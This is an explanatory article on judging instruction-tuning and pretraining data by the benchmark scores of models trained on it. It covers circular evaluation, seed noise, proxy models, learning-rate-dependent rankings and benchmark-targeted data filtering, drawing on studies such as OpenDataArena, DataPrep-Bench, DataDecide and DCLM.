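# Judging training data by benchmark scores, and when that judgement becomes circular

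## What it means to call training data good

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In the first and usually most expensive stage of making one, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts well across an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model can continue a document fluently, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may well produce five more, since the web is full of lists of questions. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to follow instructions by training it further on pairs of instructions and good responses. For example, the instruction "Put this sentence into the past tense: The river floods every spring" might be paired with the response "The river flooded every spring." Datasets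 for instruction tuning range from about a thousand such pairs to millions.

Researchers measure what the training achieved by scoring the model on a downstream benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and the score is the percentage of right answers. Benchmarks exist to compare models, but many researchers now also use them to compare datasets, and call a dataset "high quality" when a model trained on it scores well.

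### Two senses of quality

In the older sense, data quality is a property of the text. Good data has correct answers, clear wording and varied examples, all of which an editor could judge without training a model. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) starts from this sense, with methods for measuring noise and errors, and treats usefulness for training as an extension of it. Other researchers have dropped the older sense. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) define quality as training utility, not fluency, cleanliness or diversity. Training utility is how much training on a dataset raises a given model's score on given benchmarks.

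Data that is good in one sense is not good in the other more often than one might expect. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that trains models on more than a hundred public datasets and compares the results, reports a correlation of −0.51 between the clarity of a dataset's maths questions and the maths scores of the models trained on it. Clear questions may tend to be easy ones, whose answers contain little working for a model to learn from, so the correlation does not show that clarity itself does harm. Still, a buyer who had chosen maths data by the clarity of its questions would have chosen badly. Liang and colleagues found something similar when they had language models write question-and-answer pairs from textbooks and other specialist sources. Adding these pairs to a general instruction dataset often lowered scores on tests of the same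 subject.

Results of this kind are the main reason for preferring to judge data by training a model on it. *OpenDataArena* takes this preference to its limit, stating that the value of data is "demonstrated solely by its ability to concretely improve a model's capabilities". But the project measures benchmark scores, and concluding from higher scores that capabilities have improved requires a separate argument.

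### Training utility as a formula

With a slight change of notation, the definition that Liang and colleagues use is

Q(D) = Perf(train(f0, D), T)

Here D is the dataset being judged and f0 is the starting model, which for instruction data is usually a base model. The procedure "train" takes f0 and D and returns a new model. It includes every choice the trainers make, such as the number of passes over the data and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. T is the set of benchmarks, and Perf is the new model's score on T. Subtracting Perf(f0, T), the score before training, gives the gain instead of the final score. Perf(f0, T) is the same for every dataset, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking.

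The data is only one of the four inputs. *Data Shapley* (2019) proposed a way to value single training examples, and it already made each example's value depend on the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the rest of the training data. This dependence can't be ignored, because which datasets come out on top changes with the other inputs.

How well a dataset scores can depend on the starting model. *OpenDataArena* ranked the same datasets by their results with Qwen2.5 and again with its successor Qwen3, both from Alibaba, and compared the two orders by rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders agree and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.902 for maths data, 0.354 for science, 0.281 for code and −0.323 for general instruction data, where datasets that ranked higher with Qwen2.5 tended to rank lower with Qwen3. The comparison covers only the leading datasets in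 each domain, and where their scores are close, some of the changes in rank will be due to chance. The results for one dataset, LIMO, are perhaps more telling. This very small collection of worked maths problems gives stronger models a large gain for its size, yet it lowered the maths score of Llama 3.1, a weaker model from Meta.

Small changes to the training procedure can also change which dataset looks better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small model on DCLM, a well-known collection of filtered web text, and on a variant of DCLM from which near-duplicates had been removed more strictly. At the lower of two similar learning rates, DCLM gave better results on both prediction error and the average of five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the variant gave better results. Researchers usually keep such settings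 the same across datasets to make the comparison fair, but a fixed setting can favour one dataset over another. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore propose comparing datasets each at its own best settings, which in the notation above means taking the maximum of Q(D) over the permitted versions of "train". This is closer to how companies work, since they tune the settings after picking the data, but it takes much more compute.

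The benchmark set T makes the largest difference. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, states that "quality is inherently task-dependent" and illustrates this with the problem of ranking a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article without a stated purpose. The study used web text selected to resemble one benchmark at a time. A model trained on text chosen to suit HellaSwag, a test of picking the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, scored 61.5 on HellaSwag and 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25. A model trained on text chosen to suit MMLU scored 53.0 on MMLU and 50.8 on HellaSwag. Which of the two datasets is better therefore depends on the test.

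### Xie's argument

Sang Michael Xie's 2024 essay *What is data quality?* accepts this dependence and builds a definition of quality on it. People usually consider a document good if it is grammatical, rich in general facts and open about its reasoning, and if it is neither very repetitive nor random-looking, like a list of scrambled passwords. They consider a dataset good if it is large and varied and contains many such documents. Xie argues that people make these judgements because such text fits the tasks they want models to do, and nobody wants a model to generate scrambled passwords. When the usual marks of quality conflict with usefulness for those tasks, usefulness takes priority. For example, if removing irrelevant documents makes a dataset smaller and less varied but improves the scores, nobody minds the loss. Xie concludes that a measure of quality that ignores the tasks is missing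 something fundamental. Quality also depends on the model architecture, optimiser and compute budget, because these affect how well a model trained on the data performs the tasks. Xie allows that one could reduce this dependence by averaging over the set-ups that practitioners use.

Xie then asks what should be scored. Suppose each document gets its own score, and the best document on the web appears there a million times. A developer who takes the million highest-scoring documents will get a million copies of the same one. Removing duplicates would fix this case, as he notes. The general problem remains because a model learns from the whole collection, and a score for one document doesn't reflect the other documents in it.

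Scoring the dataset as a whole, as Q(D), avoids the fault. But Q(D) varies with which examples happened to be sampled, and it leaves out the known regularity that datasets of different sizes from the same source give predictable scores. So Xie assigns quality to the data-generating process, meaning the whole recipe of sources and filters that produces a dataset, since the recipe is the only thing the maker controls. Its quality at a given budget is the average of Q(D) over the datasets it would yield. Xie speaks of a process rather than a distribution because a sensible recipe changes with the budget, for instance by filtering more strictly when there is compute for only a little text. This agrees with the Apple study, which estimated that the best policy was to keep the top 3% of documents at a budget of 10^20 arithmetic operations and the top 30% at 10^23.

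This is convincing for someone who makes data. But someone who downloads a public dataset has only one sample, often with a sketchy account of how it was made, and must work with whatever quality that sample has.

If quality means fit with the tasks, as Xie defines it, the natural way to improve data is to look at the evaluations. Developers try out versions of a dataset and keep the one that scores best, read the test tasks to get a feeling for them, or select text that resembles them. Xie acknowledges that if the evaluations are supposed to be test data, "these are all forms of test set leakage ...", and that this is a big problem for comparing models by their benchmark scores. He thinks it matters less than it seems for judging data, because the real test comes from people using the model and not from "canned tasks like MMLU", and because nobody trusts benchmark scores to rank models reliably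 anyway, since the best model often depends on the use. He advises checking the result on held-out benchmarks, which played no part in any decision about the data, and disclosing which tasks guided the work.

If real users are the true test, then T in the formula is only a stand-in for them, and a developer who shapes data around T may improve results on T without improving them for users. The leak leaves the true test intact but makes the only evidence most developers have about it less reliable. Xie also separates the two stages of training. In pretraining, developers do not yet know everything they will want from the model, and evaluations can hardly cover it. In post-training, the later stages that include instruction tuning, they want particular behaviours, and selecting and evaluating data is much closer to ordinary machine learning. A suitable T is therefore easier to choose for instruction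 data, but developers also have less excuse for ignoring the ordinary rule against testing on what they have tuned for.

### What the score can miss

Anyone who holds to the older sense of quality has two good objections. The first is that a benchmark samples only some of what users need. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, note that a benchmark labelled "poetry" may contain no test of haikus. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, sorted the tasks of 43 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out work in several steps, by occupation. The tasks are concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is done on computers. Employment is a rough measure of what users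 need, since people do not use language models for every part of their jobs. Evidence from actual use is mixed. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with real conversations and found that the benchmarks focus on science and looking up facts, while users want applied knowledge and structured explanations. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) likewise finds that most public benchmarks test code, mathematics and factual recall and neglect tasks such as adjusting the tone of a text. Yet it also notes that nearly two-thirds of the high-use prompts in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic concerned technical assistance, so the emphasis on code is partly justified.

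In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, found that the benchmarks' key concepts often lack a good definition, and warns that where validity is low a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Q(D) has the same weakness, since it cannot be a better guide to the worth of data than T is to the worth of a model.

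The other objection is that training on false answers can raise a score. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write sixteen worked solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems and sorted the 48,000 solutions by whether the final answer was right. They then trained base models on either the 22,222 correct solutions or the 25,778 incorrect ones. On maths benchmarks, the models trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and 94.7% of their gain over the base models. The pattern held outside mathematics. One four-billion-parameter base model's average score on tests of general reasoning, science and coding rose from 27.4 to 37.3 with correct solutions and to 38.9 with incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that such training mostly teaches a model to break a problem into steps and keep going,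 which it can learn even from solutions that contain arithmetic slips.

That explanation also limits the finding. A solution with a wrong final answer may consist largely of sound steps, so the experiment doesn't show that a dataset can be filled with arbitrary falsehoods without harm. *Data Optimization for LLMs* states that factual errors in training data reappear as false statements in a model's output, and a maths benchmark would not detect a false statement about medicine. The objection is still valid for the two datasets in the experiment, which have nearly equal Q(D) although one gives the wrong answer to every problem. Anyone who wants to publish the data or let students learn from it also needs the older sense of quality.

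### Three things called circular

A definition, a test or an argument can be circular, but only circular tests and arguments are errors. Calling the whole approach circular, as critics sometimes do, is therefore not enough reason to dismiss it.

Defining good data as "data that raises T" resembles Edwin Boring's 1923 proposal, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, most psychologists consider Boring's definition redundant and inadequate because it implies that the tests capture everything people mean by intelligence. Some went on using the tests as if it were true because they had nothing better. If good data is defined only by its effect on T, its quality can't explain a model's score on T. "The model scored well because the data was good" then means only that the model scored well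 because it scored well. The definition isn't false, and it doesn't mislead anyone who remembers that "good" refers only to T. Liang and colleagues call their score an "operational proxy" for practical usefulness, provided that T captures the field's core abilities and that its makers chose it independently of the source material.

Suppose a team has twenty instruction datasets which, unknown to the team, are all equally useful. A model trained on any of them answers each question of a certain kind correctly with probability 0.6. The benchmark T has 100 such questions. The team trains a model on the first dataset, scores 58, and records 58 as the dataset's quality with respect to T. This definition is harmless so far. The score is a measurement with some error, and its standard deviation is √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9 points. The team then trains a model on each of the other nineteen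 datasets and keeps the dataset with the highest score. This is also harmless, because the team has to choose somehow. But the highest of twenty such scores will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, near 69. If the team now reports that its careful selection raised the score from 60 to 69, the report is false, because a model trained on the chosen dataset would still score 60 on average on 100 new questions.

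This is circular evaluation, the use of the same benchmark both to choose the data and to show that the choice was good. The score of 69 was used for both purposes but was suitable only for the first. Neuroscientists call the error double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated it in their 2009 paper, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, using a common procedure for identifying from a brain scan which task a person is performing. They used all the data to pick out the responsive points in the brain, then split the data into one half for training and one for testing. The procedure identified the task with more than 90% accuracy, where chance would give 50%. It did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers, because the selection had already used both halves. When they made the selection from separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to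 chance, and so did accuracy for the task in the real scans. Kriegeskorte and colleagues accept selection, provided the test is independent of it. They call circularity "the error that beautifies results", which helps to explain why it appeals to authors and editors.

The two jobs can also interfere when luck plays no part. If one of the twenty datasets consists of multiple-choice questions in exactly the format of T, its advantage is real and will show up again on fresh questions in that format, but a user who wants help with a letter will notice no difference. The team would need a different kind of test to discover this.

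Training a model on every candidate dataset is expensive, so researchers look for metrics that they can compute beforehand, such as the length of the responses or a rating by another model. Liang and colleagues judge such metrics by calculating each one for a pool of datasets, training a model on every dataset in the pool, and correlating the metric with the resulting benchmark scores. A high correlation shows that the metric predicts T, which is useful because it spares later users the training runs. Circular validation is the error of concluding from this correlation that the metric measures quality, and therefore that data which ranks high on it is good in some further sense. If the team in the example found that longer responses went with higher scores, it could use length to forecast scores on T, but it could not learn whether T was the right thing to forecast, however many more correlations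 with T it found.

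## Measuring a dataset by training a model on it

To compute Q(D) = Perf(train(f0, D), T), a team first fixes the base model, the training settings and the benchmarks, so that only the data varies. It also decides how much data each candidate dataset may contribute, because a larger one can score higher through size alone. It then trains a fresh copy of the base model on each dataset, scores every copy and compares the scores with a baseline. Finally, it repeats the training with several random seeds, because two runs that differ only in their seeds produce slightly different models. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples.

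The simplest baseline is the base model itself. But base models often fail a test because they don't answer in the expected form, so almost any instruction data will produce a large gain. A stricter baseline is a copy of the base model trained on an ordinary reference dataset. This comparison shows how much more the candidate dataset improves the score than data that anyone could have used.

The procedure became standard in pretraining research. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applied to text an approach that earlier work had used for captioned images. Researchers filter a common pool of 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the web, then train a standard series of models on the results to see which filter worked best. This work produced the DCLM collection, which keeps about 3.8 trillion of those tokens.

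### Ranking public instruction datasets

*OpenDataArena* applies the procedure to instruction data. By December 2025 the project had trained models on more than 120 datasets, chosen mainly for popularity and recency. It uses three base models, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, each with seven or eight billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Its leaderboard draws on more than 600 training runs and 22 benchmarks. It ranks datasets by the resulting scores because the project holds that data shows its value only by improving a model's capabilities. The design is meant to vary only the dataset.

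In practice, the datasets also differ in size, from 800 examples to more than a million, and the project doesn't cut them to a common size. To allow for this, it also divides each dataset's gain by its number of examples. Very small collections such as LIMO do best on this measure, but their scores are lower than those of the best large ones. The training settings differ too. With Qwen2.5, datasets of long worked reasoning get a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and examples of up to 32,768 tokens, while other datasets get a learning rate ten times lower and a limit of 4,096 tokens. This is sensible, since long reasoning would not fit into the shorter limit, but it means that some comparisons between datasets are also comparisons between training procedures.

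The choice between final score and gain matters when the base models differ. Training on the AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled dataset raised the maths average of Qwen2.5 by 37.7 points, to 77.4, and that of Llama 3.1 by 58.5 points, to 74.5. The two models finished almost level, but the data looks far more useful to Llama when judged by gain, mostly because Llama started much lower.

The rankings of the 23 datasets on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 agree closely for maths but less so over all domains together, where the correlation is 0.440. The six best maths datasets come in the same order on both models. On the general benchmarks, the dataset that ranked first with Qwen2.5 ranked twentieth with Qwen3, and the one that ranked third fell to twenty-second. *OpenDataArena* suggests that Qwen3 had probably already learned the material in the general datasets.

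Different training settings could also explain some of the changes in rank. The project describes the settings for the two models as identical, but the only configuration it lists for Qwen3 is the one for long reasoning. If it used that configuration for every dataset, Qwen3 was trained on the ordinary ones at ten times the learning rate used for Qwen2.5. Chance will have changed other ranks, but it is hard to tell how many because the project reports no repeated training runs with different seeds. Small differences in rank may also mean little because many of the datasets share material, as the project found when it traced their ancestry.

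### The same data helps one model and harms another

Liang and colleagues use the procedure to compare ways of making data. In the construction track of DataPrep-Bench, twelve methods generate question-and-answer pairs from the same source texts. Some methods are a single prompt to a language model, while others are fixed pipelines or agents that work through a book in steps. A base model then trains on the new pairs together with Dolly-15k, a general instruction dataset of about 15,000 examples. The baseline is the same model trained on Dolly-15k alone.

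One of the twelve methods was to ask Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to write the questions and answers directly. It wrote 3,750 pairs for finance. The table gives the scores on three finance benchmarks with and without these pairs in the training data.

| Model and training data | CPA-KQA | FinEval-KR | XFinBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly-15k only | 57.6 | 59.4 | 56.3 | 57.8 |
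| Qwen2.5-7B, with finance pairs | 37.6 | 39.6 | 55.9 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly-15k only | 12.6 | 12.4 | 20.3 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with finance pairs | 22.9 | 24.8 | 37.5 | 28.4 |

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on each constructed dataset with the same settings, and they list only one set of 3,750 finance pairs from this method, so both models received the same data. Training on these pairs lowered Qwen2.5's score by 13.4 points and raised Llama's by 13.3. The average change is almost zero, which is misleading because the pairs had a large effect on both models.

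Llama's gain may have little to do with finance. CPA-KQA consists of multiple-choice questions from accountancy exams. If they have the usual four options, random guessing would score 25. Llama's baseline of 12.6 is about half of that, so it probably often failed to choose an option at all. Two of the other finance datasets contain only 249 pairs each, less than 2% of what the model trained on, but each roughly doubled Llama's average. So few pairs could easily teach a model how to answer an exam question, but probably not that much finance.

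The results in other subjects support the same conclusion. With Llama, all twelve constructed datasets raised the averages in finance, law and medicine, and all twelve lowered them in maths, science and general knowledge. Whether the data helped therefore depended on the subject and its tests, not on who or what had written the pairs. With Qwen2.5, which had a much better baseline in finance, ten of the twelve finance datasets lowered the average.

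Still, the two models agree fairly well on how the finance datasets rank. The published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.72 across the twelve datasets, and the pairs from Claude's direct prompt come tenth on both models. Saying that this dataset has "low quality" could therefore mean that it ranks low among its rivals, which is true for both models, or that adding it makes the model worse, which is true only for Qwen2.5. A single quality score can't express both, so it needs at least the name of the base model and the baseline beside it.

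Interpreting the score also requires knowing the amount of data. Liang and colleagues ran each method to the end, as people who use such methods normally do, so the finance datasets range from 249 pairs to 111,774. A high score may reflect good pairs or merely many of them. This comparison is reasonable for choosing a method, but it doesn't show which method writes better questions.

### How much of a difference is noise

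AIME 2024, one of the maths benchmarks in DataPrep-Bench, has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. Every Qwen2.5 model in the construction track scored either 0.0 or 3.3 on it, so each answered at most one question correctly.

Such small tests can decide a ranking, because the maths average gives seven benchmarks equal weight regardless of length. One question on AIME moves the average by almost half a point. The best maths dataset for Qwen2.5, written by an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, raised the average from 23.6 to 25.5. The whole rise came from three short tests, with one more correct answer on AIME, three more on AMC 2023 and about nine more on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. Scores fell on the four longer tests, with 21 fewer correct answers on MATH-500. If every question had counted equally, the winning dataset would have scored below the baseline.

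Some of the noise comes from generating the answers. In the maths tests, Liang and colleagues sampled the models' answers with some randomness, so the same model might solve a different AIME question on a second attempt. *OpenDataArena* averages eight attempts at AIME, which reduces this noise but not the noise from training, which appears only when someone trains the model again.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, compared pretraining datasets by training 1,050 models on them, covering 25 collections of text, 14 model sizes and three seeds for each combination. At the largest size, one billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks for some collections. If two datasets each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between single runs on them has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points,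 so a lead of one or two points means very little. Averaging three seeds per dataset reduces this to about 1.6 points, though the best-scoring of many candidates will still look better than it is.

Instruction tuning may be less noisy, since every run starts from the same base model rather than from random weights. But Liang and colleagues report one score per model and dataset with no spread, and *OpenDataArena* reports no repeated runs either, so their results don't show how small a difference one can trust.

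### Letting a small model choose

Pretraining a full-size model several times on every candidate dataset is too expensive, so developers use proxy models, which are small, cheap models trained to predict which dataset will produce the best larger model. Magnusson and colleagues trained a set of models on 25 text collections to find out how often these predictions are right. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better billion-parameter model, whose score they averaged over three seeds.

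When collections were judged by their average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, a proxy with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It used roughly 2% of the larger run's compute. Some of the wrong choices will have been between nearly equal collections, where a mistake matters little. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a trend to the results of several small models and extending it to the large one. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small size.

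How well small models predict the ranking of datasets depends heavily on the benchmark. They need very little compute to predict it on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but much more on HellaSwag. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they are almost useless until they use nearly as much compute as the full run. Two properties explain much of this difference. A benchmark is a good guide if its scores change little between random seeds, as on MMLU, or if they differ widely between datasets, as on ARC Easy.

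A finer measure than accuracy can help when a benchmark is too hard for small models. Accuracy gives credit only when the model ranks the correct answer above the alternatives, so it may not show gradual improvement. Magnusson and colleagues instead recorded the probability the model gave to the correct answer. On two coding benchmarks, this raised the proxies' share of correct decisions from close to chance to about 80%. It made no such difference on two maths benchmarks.

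### Why the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Wang and colleagues point out that these models were all trained with fixed settings at each size, so the conclusions may hold only for those settings. In their experiment, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the ranking of DCLM and its more strictly deduplicated variant. They explain the reversal by considering a single training step.

Let g_D be the gradient of the prediction error on dataset D. It points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so training moves the model's parameters the opposite way, by η g_D, where η is the learning rate. Let g_val be the gradient of the error on separate validation text, which stands for what the developer wants the model to do well. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and curvature there, gives the change in the validation error:

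Δ ≈ −η (g_val · g_D) + (η²/2) (g_Dᵀ H g_D)

The first term measures how far a step that improves the model on D also improves it on the validation text. The second term contains H, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the validation error curves. When the error curves upwards along the step, a long step loses some of the improvement from the first term. Because the second term grows with the square of the learning rate η, it hardly matters when η is small and can dominate when η is larger.

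Suppose that for dataset A the first bracket is 3 and the second is 10, while for dataset B both are 2. At η = 0.1 the changes are −0.25 for A and −0.19 for B, so A is better. At η = 0.3 they are −0.45 and −0.51, so B is better. The order reverses at η = 0.25. This calculation shows how a reversal can happen, but real training takes many thousands of steps, so it doesn't prove that the reversal happened this way for DCLM. Wang and colleagues suspect that a lower learning rate suits DCLM better because its deduplication is looser.

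They propose comparing each dataset at its own best settings, which would remove the dependence on one fixed learning rate but would take many runs per dataset, even with small models. As a shortcut, they train the proxy at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, around 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, which makes the second term in the expansion almost vanish. The proxy will be a poor model, but the team needs it only to rank the datasets.

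For this to work, the order of the datasets at a tiny learning rate must match their order after tuning for the same model, and that order must stay the same as models grow. Wang and colleagues proved a version of the claim for random-feature models, which are much simpler and which they could analyse mathematically, and tested it on language models with 23 data recipes. Ten were different mixtures of sources, three were well-known web collections, six varied the share of text that a quality filter had rated highly, and four varied the strictness of deduplication. They tuned the settings of the larger models, which had up to one billion parameters, separately for each recipe.

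At the usual learning rates, the recipe rankings from three kinds of proxy had correlations below 0.75 with the ranking from a larger, tuned model. At low learning rates, the correlations rose above 0.92. A team that tried only the top few recipes from a proxy trained at the usual rates could end up with a validation error more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe would have given. Low learning rates consistently made this gap smaller.

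This is strong evidence for pretraining with a single pass over the data, but Wang and colleagues did not test repeated passes, and both *OpenDataArena* and DataPrep-Bench train on their instruction data for three passes. The remedy also makes the choice of validation text more important, because Wang and colleagues say that the ranking at a tiny learning rate mainly reflects how similar each dataset is to that text. A developer who chose validation text that didn't match the model's intended use would get a very stable ranking of the datasets for some other use.

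### Testing slices of a dataset

Many web collections come with a quality score for every document, and developers usually keep everything above some threshold. In *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a method called quantile benchmarking to find out what lies at each level of the score before they mixed data for a two-billion-parameter model. They sorted a collection by its score, cut equal slices at chosen points and trained a small model on each slice. For DCLM they used five slices, beginning at the very top and at the top 15%, 30%, 45% and 60%. The five runs together took about 2% of the compute that one pass of the two-billion-parameter model over the collection would have taken.

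The slices give more information than a threshold, because training a model on all the documents above a threshold measures only their average effect. When Luo and colleagues continued training an existing model on each slice, the top slice of DCLM and the one at 60% differed by about 8% on ARC Easy but only 2% on MMLU. On HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, documents with higher quality scores sometimes led to worse results. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, was generally better than DCLM for academic knowledge but slightly worse for common sense about everyday situations. With results for each slice, a developer can choose a mixture for a particular purpose, which a single score for each collection would not allow.

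### Whether rankings survive more compute

All these methods assume that the dataset that does better in a small test will also do better in the full-scale run. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found a case in which it does not. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept about half of the text, and the strictest, DCLM's, kept about 2%. They trained larger and larger models on each version for longer and longer, repeating the text many times, and recorded the lowest prediction error each version could reach. This extends the idea of comparing datasets at their best settings by including model size and training length among those settings.

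The unfiltered text was the worst of the six versions when compute was low, but it became the best when a large enough model was trained for long enough. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. At 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens of training. Researchers using a proxy model of that size would therefore have chosen to filter, however long they trained it.

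The amount of text also matters. For a model with one billion parameters and a sample of 670 million tokens, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb, a filtered version that keeps 13% of the text, after about one pass. With a sample of ten billion tokens, it took about ten passes. By extending such trends, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full 240 trillion tokens would overtake their filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. The estimate also extends far beyond the experiments, so filtering is still the better choice for anyone training today. The result agrees with the Apple study's finding that filters should become looser as budgets grow.

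Mohri and colleagues tested whether junk can help by adding documents whose words they had shuffled at random to the training data. Small models got worse, but larger ones trained for long enough did better than they had without the shuffled documents, presumably because a model can still learn from a shuffled sentence about France that "Paris" and "France" belong together. False statements in normal prose are a different problem, because a model trained on enough repetitions of the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will probably learn it. Mohri and colleagues don't expect scale to prevent this, but they found few such errors when they checked web documents related to four MMLU subjects.

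Magnusson and colleagues had concluded from the success of their small proxies that such reversals are fairly rare, although the trends in their data often cross. The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different conditions. Magnusson and colleagues stop at one billion parameters and mostly compare curated collections with each other, whereas Mohri and colleagues compare filtered with unfiltered text and repeat the text many times. Neither study includes instruction tuning, where datasets are much smaller and repeated passes are normal, so it remains unclear how often a longer run or a larger model would reverse a ranking there.

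## Selecting data to suit a benchmark

A team that compares datasets by Q(D) will normally keep the one with the highest score, so the benchmarks in T help to determine what the data contains, even if nobody copies a test question. If the team drops a filter because it lowered the score, some documents stay in the dataset only because they suit T. After a few dozen such decisions, the dataset may fit T rather closely, though no one could say which documents were responsible. Luck will also inflate the winning score, as it did with the twenty equal datasets.

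More directly, developers can choose example texts for their effect on benchmark scores, then train a filter to find similar text. They can also take a few sample tasks from a benchmark and search for training data that resembles them, or that would change the model as those tasks would. Or they can build a whole dataset around named benchmarks and say so. All three are benchmark targeting, though only developers who do the last are likely to call it that. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* argues that every method of selecting data has a target, which often stays implicit because researchers arrive at it by trial and error.

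### A filter trained on model examples

The DataComp-LM researchers produced the DCLM collection in 2024 by filtering web pages with a fastText classifier, a small and very fast program for sorting texts. They trained it on positive examples from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple terms, and from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The negative examples were ordinary web pages. The classifier then scored the whole web collection, and the researchers kept the documents that looked most like the positive examples.

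The researchers found this pair of examples by picking candidates by hand and testing them systematically against benchmarks, although the choice looks like a judgement about good writing. The resulting filter beat several more elaborate ones. The benchmarks therefore influenced the data indirectly, through the examples.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested whether such filters work by finding web pages that resemble their examples. Their Apple study, *The Data-Quality Illusion*, used five sets of "high-quality" reference text, including the DataComp-LM pair. For each set, they trained a classifier, used it to filter a large web collection more and more strictly, and trained models with 350 million parameters on what was left. Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter, except that the strictest filter based on mathematical web pages did worse. They also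 measured how well the same models predicted the reference text, which should have improved too if the filter had been collecting similar text. With four of the five sets, it improved at first and then got worse. For two of those four, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text less well than a model trained on the unfiltered web.

The explanation lies in what a classifier learns. An ideal classifier ranks a document x by the ratio

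r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x)

where p_ref(x) is the probability of finding such a document in the reference text and p_web(x) the probability of finding it on the web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the reference text and 4% of the web, while another makes up 1% of the reference text and 0.1% of the web. The ratios are 0.5 and 10. A strict filter will keep the second kind and discard the first, although the first is twice as common in the reference text. The filter rewards distance from the ordinary web as well as likeness to the reference.

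Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by sorting one reference set, a collection of scientific writing, into tenths by the classifier's score. Stricter filtering steadily improved the models' predictions on the top tenth and made them much worse on the bottom tenth. The higher tenths were also closer in content to ARC-Easy, which explains why the benchmark score could rise while prediction of the whole reference set got worse. ARC-Easy's own questions were the only one of the five reference sets for which prediction and benchmark accuracy improved together, and they gave the highest accuracy.

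They also tested whether the classifier's score measures cleanliness. A model trained on clean text can do better on dirty text than a model trained on dirty text, because clean text is so much easier to learn from. This happened when the researchers made dirty text by shuffling tokens, but not when they compared documents with high and low classifier scores. The score seems to measure something closer to style or subject than to cleanliness. If so, a developer can't tell by reading a reference set whether it will make a good filter, which may be why the DataComp-LM researchers had to find theirs by trial.

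### Benchmark-targeted ranking

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, published by Apple researchers in July 2025, introduces benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which selects data to match the benchmarks themselves rather than a reference text.

The method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers embedded ten million randomly sampled web documents and more than 14,000 benchmark questions, with an equal number from each benchmark. For each question, they ranked the documents by similarity to it. Each document's score was its best rank for any question. To reach the top tenth, a document had to be among the nearest 200 (0.002%) for at least one question.

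Using the best rank worked better than averaging over all the questions. In smaller trial runs, the models' average benchmark score was 62.2 with the first method and 58.2 with the second. A page about photosynthesis may be very useful for one biology question and irrelevant to thousands of others, so averaging would tend to discard it in favour of pages that are moderately close to all the questions.

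Ranking billions of documents this way would take too much compute, so the researchers trained a fastText classifier to tell the top tenth of the sample from the rest. They ran it over the whole collection and kept the highest-scoring 10% of the text, measured in tokens. The classifier was right only about three-quarters of the time. Larger classifiers were more accurate but did not select better data, and the researchers cannot explain why.

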